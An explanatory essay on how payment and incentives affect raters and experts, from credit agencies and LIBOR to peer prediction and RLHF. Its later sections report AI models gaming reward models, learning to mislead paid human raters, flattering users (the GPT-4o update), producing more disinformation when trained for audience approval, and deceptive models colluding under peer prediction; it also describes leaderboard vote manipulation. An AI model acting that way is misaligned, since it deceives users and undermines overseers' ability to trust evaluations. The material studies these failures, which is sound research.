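Later evidence points more clearly to bias. Duflo and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang's study of one agency's ratings of securities built from pools of loans. The team that monitored the ratings judged these securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients and issued the ratings. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Both teams worked for the same agency, so the error is unlikely to have come from a lack of expertise there.

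Ratings also began to matter more in 1975, when the US Securities and Exchange Commission tied the capital that securities dealers must hold to bond ratings from certain recognised agencies. A higher rating then changed what regulations required as well as informing investors, so recognised agencies could keep some of their business even if investors trusted them less.

### When several answers are honest

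The London Inter-Bank Offered Rate (LIBOR) relied on the judgment of people who worked for interested parties. Each day, a panel of banks answered a question that began "At what rate could you borrow funds", as quoted in Mondaq's *UK Supreme Court quashes LIBOR and EURIBOR convictions*. An administrator dropped the highest and lowest answers and averaged the rest. The same banks traded contracts whose value depended on the result. LIBOR and its euro equivalent, EURIBOR, eventually affected hundreds of trillions of dollars of financial products, including mortgages and pensions, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Criminal proceedings/matters concluded* (2025).

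A small change in one answer could be worth a lot of money. Suppose eight answers count towards the average, and one bank raises its answer from 2.50% to 2.52%. The average rises by 0.0025 percentage points. For a trader whose contracts pay three months' interest on $10 billion, that is worth $62,500. Dropping extreme answers does not prevent this, because neither answer has to be extreme. The bank could probably defend either one, since its borrowing cost to two decimal places was a matter of opinion.

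Tom Hayes, a former trader at the Swiss bank UBS, admitted asking the people who submitted the rates to choose figures that would help his trades, but said he had only asked for figures within the range the bank could honestly give. In 2015 a jury convicted him of conspiracy to defraud, and he received 14 years in prison, reduced to 11 on appeal. Carlo Palombo, a former Barclays trader, received four years in 2019 for a similar offence involving EURIBOR.

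In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed both convictions in *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025). The judge at Hayes's trial had told the jury that if a bank considered its trading interests at all, its answer could not legally be honest. The Supreme Court disagreed, ruling that an answer was false only if it wasn't the submitter's real opinion, which was for the jury to decide. The directions to Palombo's jury had the same basic fault. The court also ruled that the law did not limit a bank to a single correct figure, because it could choose from a range of borrowing rates.

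The court said there was "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted Hayes. It did not rule that the traders had acted properly, or that asking for a helpful figure was always lawful. A jury could treat the request as evidence that the submitter did not believe the figure. The Serious Fraud Office's *Response to Supreme Court judgment* (2025) said a retrial would not be in the public interest. The following month, the office said it had assessed six other people and that the same problem could apply to five of them. LIBOR had gone out of use by 2024.

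The case shows how hard it is to punish someone for shading a figure within the range of honest estimates. A prosecutor has to show what the submitter really believed to prove that the figure was false. A submitter who has gradually come to believe the convenient figure hasn't lied, but the bias still moves the rate. The accuracy bonus in Gujarat avoided this problem because it depended on the gap between two measurements, not on the auditor's motive. LIBOR had no such check, because nobody could measure the rate at which a bank *could* have borrowed if it hadn't done so.

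### When does reputation keep experts honest?

*An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* cites several studies which found that how rating agencies are paid affects their ratings. It also describes a defence of issuer-paid ratings, which is that an agency's whole business depends on investors' trust, so no single fee is worth risking it. But a reputation for accuracy protects an expert's verdict from the payer's influence only if people can discover the errors and the expert loses business as a result.

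A surveyor who works for house buyers meets both conditions. If sellers hired her instead, overlooking damp would help the sale, and a reputation for leniency would bring her work.

Factories in Gujarat hired their own pollution auditors. In *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms that factories had chosen. Fifteen of the firms under-reported pollution on average, and for seven the error was too large to put down to chance. The worst under-reported by 1.5 standard deviations. Yet some auditors were accurate and stayed in business, even though most factories wanted low readings.

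The likely reason is that the regulator knew which auditors to trust. Its head said the board could tell good auditors from bad ones. A clean factory could therefore hire an accurate auditor to show that it was clean. Factories with an auditor at the 75th percentile of accuracy received about 22% fewer costly penalties than those with one at the 25th. The more accurate auditors also seemed to earn about 12% more per audit, but with only 17 firms, that difference could be due to chance. Dirty factories had little reason to pay for accuracy, so the honest auditors never drove the others out of the market.

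In the other cases, reputation was a weaker check on bias. Investors could see which bonds defaulted, but a default can take years, and even a bond that was rated well-judgedly at the time sometimes defaults. With LIBOR, an outsider could hardly tell an honest answer from one shaded slightly in the bank's favor. A forensic psychologist may care a great deal about being known as objective but can't correct a bias they don't see. Lawyers also have reason to rehire an expert whose scores helped them.

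## Do paid raters judge worse than unpaid ones?

Paid raters don't generally judge worse than unpaid ones. Pay improves their work when extra effort makes a difference and the client can check the result. When nobody checks, higher pay tends to produce longer answers or more of them, and many paid workers now hand the job to a chatbot. If the client has no known correct answers to check against, they can pay raters for agreeing with one another, but raters may find it easier to agree on something other than the truth. Unpaid votes also become less informative once other people can make money from the result.

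### What a higher price buys

Google Answers, which ran from 2002 to 2006, let people post a question and offer between $2 and $200 for an answer. Google chose who could answer and paid them three quarters of the price. Askers rated answers from one to five stars and could demand a refund.

In 2005 Chen, Ho and Kim tested whether a higher price bought better answers (*Knowledge Market Design*, 2008). They posted 100 real questions that people had sent to a free online library. They offered $20 for some, $30 for others, and $20 plus a $10 tip for the rest. The tip was either guaranteed or conditional on a good answer. They received 76 answers and could use 75. Graduate students trained in library reference work rated these answers, along with 125 from the site's archive, without knowing the price or who had written them. Eight students rated each answer.

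Across all 200 answers, each extra dollar was associated with about 13 more words but no improvement in quality. The best predictor of quality was the answerer's average star rating from earlier customers. In the 75 experimental answers alone, a higher price did not significantly increase length. The link between price and length comes mainly from the archive, where askers set their own prices and may have offered more for questions that needed long answers. An experiment this small could have missed a modest difference in quality between $20 and $30 answers.

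*Predictors of answer quality in online Q&A sites* (Harper, Raban and colleagues, 2008) reached the opposite conclusion. The researchers posted 126 questions on several sites, according to the press release *Study finds you get what you pay for* (2008), and got the best answers by paying $10 or more on Google Answers. Paying $3 got answers no better than those on Yahoo! Answers, which was free. Both studies could be right, since raising a price from $3 to $10 may matter more than raising it from $20 to $30.

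Chen and colleagues suspect that the two studies got different results because they used different judges. The raters in the other study were English undergraduates, and people without training in finding information tend to give longer answers higher marks. These raters also scored each official answer together with the unpaid comments below it. If Chen and colleagues are right, the extra money led to longer answers, which the raters mistook for better ones.

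Experiments with crowd workers suggest that the form of payment matters as much as the amount. *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (Mason and Watts, 2009) found that people who earned more per task did more tasks but did them no more accurately. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Slivkins and colleagues, 2015) tested bonuses for accuracy instead. The bonuses improved proofreading, where a second look finds more mistakes, but not tasks in which extra effort added little. They also had to be large enough for workers to notice. A client can pay such a bonus only if it can measure accuracy, as the regulator in Gujarat could when engineering colleges repeated the auditors' readings.

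### When a small payment is worse than none

A very small payment can produce worse work than no payment. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) gave Israeli students a fixed sum for turning up and then set them 50 questions from an intelligence test. Students who were offered nothing more answered about 28 correctly on average. Those offered a tenth of a shekel (about three US cents at the time) for each correct answer averaged only 23. One shekel per answer raised the average to about 35, and three shekels raised it no further.

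One explanation is that the students had been working out of pride or interest, and the tiny payment made the test look like a badly paid job. The larger payments more than made up for any pride or interest they displaced. The test had an answer key, so the students could earn more only by getting more answers right. We can therefore learn a lot from the experiment about effort, but little about raters whose mistakes nobody can detect.

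On Google Answers, pay and unpaid motives seem to have worked together. *How social motivation enhances economic activity and incentives in the Google Answers* followed about 500 answerers and more than 70,000 questions, and found that prices and tips did not fully explain who took part and that comments from other users also mattered. According to *The incentive structure in an online information market*, money attracted answerers, while ratings and conversation kept them coming back. But people who stay longer have more time to collect comments, so the comments may not have caused them to stay. And because the site paid everyone who gave an official answer, we can't tell from its records how the same people would have behaved without pay.

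### Raters who ask a chatbot

A paid worker can now have a language model do the work and still collect the fee. Veselovsky and colleagues (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) estimated that 33–46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, used language models when asked to write summaries. Summaries are unusually easy to give to a model, so the figure may not apply to other tasks.

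By 2025 the share of workers who appeared to use AI depended heavily on where a client recruited. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, a rival aimed at academic researchers. They recorded what people copied, pasted and typed, and flagged anyone who both copied the questions and pasted in long passages from elsewhere, pasted something into every written answer, or admitted using AI. They flagged 84% of participants on Mechanical Turk and 8% on Prolific.

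Both groups earned $1.25, so the amount of pay does not explain the gap. The two sites attract different people, and 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together or were the same person. Everyone in the study had an approval rate above 98% from earlier clients, but that rate evidently did little to predict who would do the work themselves.

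*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* gives a similar figure for Prolific. Its analysis of keystrokes from 928 participants in mid-2025 found that about 9% had pasted in answers from AI or another outside source, even though the surveys tried to deter this. In a survey of about 800 Prolific users, nearly a third said they had used a language model in some of their survey work, according to Stanford's business school. The two figures are compatible because someone who has used a chatbot for one survey may not use it for every survey.

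Clients have some ways to discourage AI use. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, they suspected none of them of using it, compared with four of the 50 they hadn't asked. When they blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected AI use fell but stayed above 27%, and 29% of participants now gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy.

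In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers who collect such data, 100 of whom had paid crowd workers for written answers. Forty-four of the 100 had noticed workers using language models, and most of them had expected it and taken precautions. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of this survey, which hadn't prohibited it.

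All these figures concern written answers. A rater who only clicks on the better of two answers doesn't paste anything, so the same methods would miss a rater who asked a chatbot which to choose. The evidence on raters who train AI is mostly anecdotal. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to contractors who help improve OpenAI's models, some by rating and criticising ChatGPT's replies. One said that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught using AI. Mercor, a company that supplies such contractors, said it bans the practice and immediately removes anyone it catches. Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst answer.

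The contractors who check other people's work are told not to explain why they suspect someone, because the explanation would help people avoid detection. One sign they look for is very fast work. That may not catch many people, since the participants Xu and Malkin flagged were slower, taking a median of ten minutes compared with six for the others, though the difference was not statistically significant.

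Using a chatbot can make a group of raters less accurate even if it makes each of them more accurate. If five raters are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 94% of the time. If all five instead copy their answers from the same chatbot, which is right 85% of the time, their majority is right only 85% of the time. The client may well take their constant agreement as a sign of quality.

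### Unpaid votes on a valuable ranking

LMArena, originally called Chatbot Arena, ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The voters are unpaid, but a high rank is good advertising for the model's developer, so developers have a reason to study what voters like.

In April 2025 Meta announced its Llama 4 models and advertised a second-place score on LMArena. The score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. The public version later ranked around thirtieth. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and it changed its rules.

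*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the site before the launch. It criticised LMArena for letting a few large developers test many versions and publish only the best score. LMArena disputed parts of the analysis. But the best of many scores is partly due to luck, even if nobody tunes anything (regressional Goodhart). If 27 versions are equally good and random error typically moves a score by 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

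The voters may have judged as carefully as before, while developers changed the answers to suit them. Voters tend to prefer long answers with headings and bullet points, and in 2024 LMArena began publishing rankings that adjust for length and formatting. Such adjustments work only for habits that someone has noticed and can measure.

Fake votes are another risk. Huang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that an attacker could identify which model had written an anonymous answer more than 95% of the time. In their simulations, about a thousand votes were enough to change a model's rank. They did not show that anyone had carried out such an attack, and they worked with LMArena on defences.

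Replacing votes with bets would remove the advantage of fake accounts, because 90 accounts that bet $1 each move a price no further than one account that bets $90. *Reputation Markets* (Yan and Van Roy, 2008) models a market in which people trade on the quality of a piece of online content. The model supports the argument that manipulators subsidise other traders, as long as the price tracks quality closely enough. But the contracts in the model pay out according to future advertising revenue, which a misleading headline can also raise.

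### Paying raters to agree

Peer prediction pays raters according to how their reports relate to other raters' reports, so it needs no ground truth. The simplest version pays two raters $1 each if they give the same label.

Consider two raters who look at photographs of walls and label each wall "damp" or "dry". Half of the walls are damp, and each rater sees the true condition 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. When one rater sees damp, the wall is damp with 80% probability, so the chance that the other rater also sees damp is

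0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

If the other rater is honest, a rater who sees damp earns 68 cents on average by reporting "damp" and 32 cents by reporting "dry". The payoffs are reversed for a rater who sees dry. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither rater can gain by changing strategy alone.

Always saying "damp" is another equilibrium. If one rater always says it, the other earns $1 by doing the same and nothing by saying "dry". Each rater then earns $1 per wall instead of 68 cents without looking at the photographs, and their labels don't show which walls are damp.

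When one label is much more common than the other, honesty may not be an equilibrium. If only 10% of walls are damp, a rater who sees damp should still expect the other rater to see dry 62% of the time, so they will earn more by saying "dry". To fix this, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005 that the client turn each report into a forecast of the other rater's report and pay for the forecast with a proper scoring rule. Here, a report of "damp" becomes a 38% forecast that the other rater will say "damp", and a report of "dry" becomes a 22% forecast. An honest report produces the forecast that the rater believes, so it earns the most when the other rater is honest.

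However, if the client pays $1 minus the Brier penalty, a truthful report earns only about three cents more than a false one. If both raters always say "dry", each earns 95 cents per wall, compared with an average of 81 cents when both are honest. The client could multiply all payments by ten to make honesty worth 30 cents, but the gain from agreeing to cheat would also rise, from 14 cents to $1.40. The client also has to know in advance how common damp is and how accurate the raters are.

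*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao, Chen and Adams, 2014), the first controlled online experiment on a peer prediction payment, tested whether people would choose the honest equilibrium because it is the obvious one, as some mathematicians and economists had hoped. In each round of a repeated game, players privately learned which of two kinds of sweet they had received, then reported one. Under peer prediction, players often learned to coordinate on uninformative reports, even in versions of the game where some of these reporting patterns paid less than honesty or were not equilibria. When players earned a flat amount whatever they reported, most told the truth consistently.

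Flat pay had an advantage in this game because the players already knew which sweet they had, so telling the truth took no effort. A rater has to study a photograph, and flat pay gives them no financial reason to do that. The experiment shows that paying for agreement can corrupt reports that people would otherwise have given honestly, but it doesn't show which payment is better when careful judgement is hard work.

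### Penalising empty agreement

Later payment rules are designed so that raters earn nothing by agreeing without checking. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, do this by comparing raters' answers across many tasks. In a simple version of their idea, a rater earns $1 for agreeing with another rater about the same wall but loses $1 if their labels for two different walls match. Two raters who always say "damp" match in both cases, so they earn nothing. Honest raters agree more often about the same wall than about different ones, so they earn money on average.

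The table shows each rater's average earnings per wall when half the walls are damp. The last row assumes the chatbot calls half the walls damp and gives both raters the same answer.

| What both raters do | $1 for agreeing | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Report what they see | $0.68 | $0.18 |
| Always say "damp" | $1.00 | $0.00 |
| Flip a coin | $0.50 | $0.00 |
| Report what the same chatbot says | $1.00 | $0.50 |

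The penalty makes honesty more profitable than repeating one label, but raters earn even more by all asking the same chatbot. Its answers vary from wall to wall, so the rule treats them as information, whether or not they have anything to do with damp. If half the photographs were taken in daylight, raters could earn just as much by reporting whether each one was. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) make the general objection that when raters can all easily observe some feature, they can coordinate on it instead of on quality.

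In another approach, Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004), people answer a question and predict how others will answer it. They earn a reward for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. People who hold a view tend to give higher estimates of how many others share it than people who don't hold it, so honest answers tend to be "surprisingly common". The proof assumes a very large group of people who would draw the same conclusions from the same evidence.

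### Letting the last forecast settle the market

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) presents a market that applies peer prediction to forecasts on questions whose answers nobody can check. People forecast one at a time, and each sees the earlier forecasts. After every forecast, the market may close at random. Most participants are then paid by how close they came to the final forecast, which stands in for the truth because the last forecaster has seen the most information.

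The last few participants receive a flat fee, since nobody with more information follows them. Random closing stops the final forecaster from exploiting being last, because nobody knows in advance which forecast will be the last. If the market has a 5% chance of closing after each forecast, each forecaster has only a 5% chance of deciding what everyone else earns.

The proof that honesty is an equilibrium depends on a common prior, which means that before seeing any evidence, all participants hold the same beliefs about the question and about what each piece of evidence would mean. They can then disagree only because they have seen different evidence. In *Carroll Mechanisms*, Brown and McCormick (2026) considered using such a market to help groups make decisions, and worried about this assumption. They also list other assumptions, including that participants have no stake in the answer and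 that their forecasts don't change it.

Suppose participants fall into two camps with different priors, where 60% will always put a claim at 80% and 40% will always put it at 20%. If the last forecaster is equally likely to be any of them and reports honestly, the final forecast will average 56%. A member of the smaller camp who wants to maximise earnings should report 56% instead of 20%. The market then pays people for guessing how large each camp is, much as a vote would.

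*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is more dismissive, calling such a market a bubble without a fundamental value. That is too strong if the common prior holds, because later forecasters then have good reason to use the information in earlier forecasts. But if they don't use it, nothing outside the market corrects the price. The review describes one project in which participants bet on whether scientific findings would replicate, and researchers settled the bets using the final prices because the replications were taking too long. The review points out that this did not test the idea, because the participants had expected the replication results to settle their bets.

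### How to bribe a majority for nothing

A token vote that rewards the majority also pays people to agree with each other, and a briber may be able to corrupt it without paying any bribes. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, described this "P + epsilon attack" in 2015.

Suppose 101 people vote on whether a wall is damp, and everyone in the majority earns $1. The wall is dry. A briber promises $1.10 to anyone who votes "damp", but only if "damp" loses. Someone who votes "damp" now earns $1 from the voting system if "damp" wins and $1.10 from the briber if it loses. Someone who votes "dry" earns $1 if "dry" wins and nothing otherwise. Voting "damp" never pays less and nearly always pays more, so if voters care only about money, they all choose it, "damp" wins, and the briber owes nothing.

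Voters have to believe the promise, so the briber can lock the money in a program that pays out automatically. If "damp" loses, at most 50 people voted for it, so the briber needs to lock up only $55. The amount depends on what voters earn, not on what the vote decides, so the same $55 could change the outcome of a contract worth millions.

Real voters may refuse a bribe out of honesty. Concern for the value of their tokens is a weaker deterrent, because a small holder's vote will almost certainly not change the result. Allowing appeals to a larger group can protect a voting system by raising the sum a briber has to lock up. Even without a briber, rewarding people who vote with the majority encourages them to vote as they expect others to, which may have contributed to Polymarket's mistaken mineral-deal settlement in March 2025.

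### Peer prediction for language models

Peer prediction may suit language models better than people, because a developer can have the same models answer thousands of questions and calculate how well one answer predicts another. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to evaluate and train models without an answer key. They aimed to let a weak model oversee much stronger ones.

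Several models answer the same question. A separate model, which the researchers call the expert, then estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without help and then after reading another model's answer. The second model's score is

log(probability with its answer) − log(probability without it).

It scores about 1.1 if its answer raises the probability from 10% to 30%, and about −0.7 if its answer misleads the expert and lowers the probability to 5%. The expert never has to decide which answer is right. The idea is that someone who understands a problem can help others predict both correct answers and common mistakes, while a false answer is less useful.

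For the training test, Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour) on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less truthful. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, using an expert about one sixtieth of its size. This restored most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than training on a judge's direct verdicts, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

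They also compared the two methods at telling honest models from models instructed to deceive. A judge did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction got better as the size gap widened, and still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times larger than the expert. The researchers' explanation is that a weaker expert can work out less of the answer alone and relies more on what it reads, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and earns a lower score. They found the same pattern with a model that had learned through ordinary RLHF to mislead people.

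Peer prediction was less successful at identifying correct answers. With a half-billion-parameter expert, the correlation between a model's score and whether its answer was right was 0.19. A direct judge with 7 billion parameters did slightly better, at 0.24. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the peer prediction correlation was −0.16, so higher scores tended to go with wrong answers. Correlations with a yes-or-no result tend to be low even for a useful score, but that doesn't explain a negative one. A developer with a capable and trustworthy judge would do better to use that judge directly.

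The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method therefore worked best in subjects where people can often check answers by other means, and poorly in some subjects where a substitute for ground truth would be most useful.

The theory has the same weak point as self-resolving markets. If all the models share a prior, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays any of them more. A second theorem drops the shared prior but requires a large, varied pool of models and experts whose priors come from the same population. It guarantees only that lying while the others are honest gains very little. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models may disagree less about science and mathematics, which would help explain the better results there.

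Neither theorem rules out collusion. In one test with four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive model scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive models scored better. With a much smaller expert, honest models still scored better than deceptive ones when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. Even without communicating, copies of one model, or models trained on similar data, may make the same mistakes, and each mistake then helps the expert predict the others.

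The training test also gave the model little chance to exploit the scoring. The researchers trained the model on a fixed set of scored answers, so it could not keep trying new answers and learn which ones raised its score. A developer who used peer prediction as a continuing reward would give it that chance, and models trained on the same reward could gradually develop a shared habit that makes their answers easy to predict.

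## What happens when AI models are trained on a judge's approval?

Training an AI model on a judge's approval can make the judge less reliable, even if nobody bribes the judge and the judge's standards never change. The model produces many answers, and training makes the approved ones more common, including those the judge approved by mistake. Raters accepted more wrong answers from models trained this way, even though they earned more for being right. OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT's model that flattered people, and blamed the flattery partly on training with users' ratings. Training does less damage when someone can check the answers, and some kinds of error shrink when judges have more help or the developer keeps collecting new ratings.

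### How training finds a judge's mistakes

Training is an answer market in which one answerer makes a huge number of attempts. Each round makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the next round starts from the adjusted model. A person who gets a wrong answer accepted on the twentieth try has to start again with the next question, but training carries over whatever scored well.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the problem with three possible answers to one prompt. In a version adapted to the old house, a model asked about damp gives a careful answer 49% of the time, a vague one 49% of the time, and a poor one padded with impressive references 2% of the time. An expert with plenty of time would rate their quality at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The judge notices quality but also likes references, so each answer's score is 0.6 times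 its quality, plus 0.4 if it has references. The three scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

The judge works well on the model's original answers. Padded answers are rare among them, so when two answers differ in kind, the judge prefers the better one 92% of the time.

A common form of RLHF moves the model towards a new set of probabilities, in which each answer's share is proportional to

original probability × *e*^(score/*λ*).

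The developer chooses *λ*, and a smaller value means stronger pressure to score well.

| Pressure | Careful | Vague | Padded | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| *λ* = 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| *λ* = 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| *λ* = 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Mild pressure improves the answers, mainly by replacing vague ones with careful ones, but strong pressure makes them worse than they were before training. By that point, when two answers differ in kind, one is nearly always careful and the other padded, and the judge always prefers the padded one. The judge's accuracy on pairs that differ in kind has fallen from 92% to almost zero, even though it would still give each answer the same score as before. A developer who watched only the average score would see it rise steadily.

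Training a model on a judge's approval changes which answers the judge sees, but unlike a bribe, it doesn't change the verdict on a given answer. A developer who retested the judge on the old answers would therefore find nothing wrong. Threatening the judge with a penalty wouldn't help, because the judge is already honest. The model doesn't need to intend to fool the judge, or even know that one exists. A briber has to weigh the cost of corrupting a source against the gain, but the developer is already paying for the training in the hope of better answers.

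A judge's past accuracy is therefore the wrong thing to rely on. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) says that a reward model has to be reliable in the parts of the output space "that optimization will actively seek out". Optimization can lead to odd parts of that space. For example, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

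### A curve that rises and then falls

Researchers call this pattern *over-optimisation*, and OpenAI first measured it carefully. Measuring it with people would have taken a huge number of ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true scores. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels, then optimised answers against the smaller models and tracked how the true score changed.

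The true score rose at first and then fell. To measure how far optimisation had gone, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the model's choice of answers hasn't changed and grows as the new choices become less like the old ones. If *d* is the square root of that divergence, then picking the best of many answers changes the true score by about

*d*(*α* − *βd*),

where *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and is back to zero at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log *d* in place of the second *d*. The researchers fitted the first formula to searches of up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted what would happen with 60,000.

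Noise alone would not normally cause this fall. If the smaller reward model's score were the truth plus well-behaved random error (regressional Goodhart), harder optimisation would bring smaller gains than the score predicted, but not losses. Reward models with more parameters or more training data allowed larger gains. Those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but repeating the same ones four times did not.

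Some newer methods drop the separate reward model and adjust the chatbot directly on pairs of answers that people have compared, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fitted these methods well, using GPT-4's preferences as a substitute for the truth. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. According to a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the decline can begin before training has finished its first pass through the data.

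More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) estimated how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, they treated a judge with 70 billion parameters as the truth and trained much smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. They found that if a developer allows a KL divergence of *K* and has *M* comparisons, the attainable gain grows roughly with the square root of *K* or of log *M*, whichever is smaller. The formula fitted their results closely, and they proved a matching limit for a simplified model of training.

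Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, so by this rule it raises the ceiling on improvement by only about 41%. The allowed divergence should grow only as fast as log *M*. Training beyond that limit cannot improve the answers and may make them worse.

All these experiments used one AI model's judgments as the ground truth for another. They show how a reward model's scores diverge from those of the judge it imitates, but they don't show whether training can also mislead a human judge.

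### Raters who accepted more wrong answers

Models trained on approval can mislead people too, even when those people are paid more for being accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and earned $3 if they were correct and $1.50 if they weren't. In the second, a model wrote a short program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests.

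The researchers trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model based on raters' verdicts on similar arguments and once with one based on votes from LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. They had noticed that raters usually wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in the official set.

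In all three cases, training raised the share of answers that raters approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The table shows how often raters accepted the model's answers to questions it got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, raters' verdicts | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
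| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

With the first reward, the raters' overall error rate rose from 43% to 59%, which is worse than chance. The programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so the rise was not due to less effort.

The answers had changed instead. The trained reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs often passed the raters' improvised tests. A detector that uses a model's internal activity had almost perfectly identified a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance here. This is consistent with a model learning to mislead without anything like a plan to deceive, although a poor detector would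 give the same result.

The models had about 7 billion parameters and were weak even by 2024 standards, so these percentages are not estimates for current chatbots. Nobody seems to have published results from the same test, with paid raters and known answers, for the leading models of 2026. Stronger models make fewer mistakes on tasks this easy, but people also use them for harder tasks, where mistakes would be harder for raters to spot.

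### Pleasing users and audiences

OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT shows that approval can mislead a developer outside the laboratory. On 24 April 2025 the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and four days later began withdrawing it. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the user ratings probably made things worse because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much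 on short-term feedback".

This could have happened even if every user rated answers honestly. Someone who presses thumbs-up after a reassuring answer may well have liked it, but that doesn't mean it helped them. Most users probably can't tell at that moment whether the reassurance was good advice.

The update also passed OpenAI's checks. It did well on the standard tests, but none of them measured flattery. A small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but that trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it could hardly reveal that the ratings were at fault. Although some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, OpenAI released it because users had responded well. The company later called this "the wrong call" and promised to test for flattery and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the numbers look good.

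OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. The case is therefore stronger evidence about how flattery can get past a company's checks than about how much of it came from the ratings.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), a controlled experiment on training models to please an audience, gave more mixed results than its headline figures suggest. Two open models with 8 billion parameters wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about real products, candidates and news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people with different personalities, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. El and Zou trained each model on the winning versions and, in a second method, also trained it to predict the audience's reasons. Another model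 then checked the new messages for falsehoods and other harmful content, and people checked that model's accuracy.

The largest change was in social media posts by Qwen, one of the two models. After training with the second method, its posts beat the untrained model's posts 57.5% of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, which El and Zou report as a 189% increase. The share of misleading sales pitches by Llama, the other model, rose 14%, from 2.3% to 2.6%, or about three more pitches per thousand. With 1,024 test products, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Llama's social media posts became more popular while the share containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

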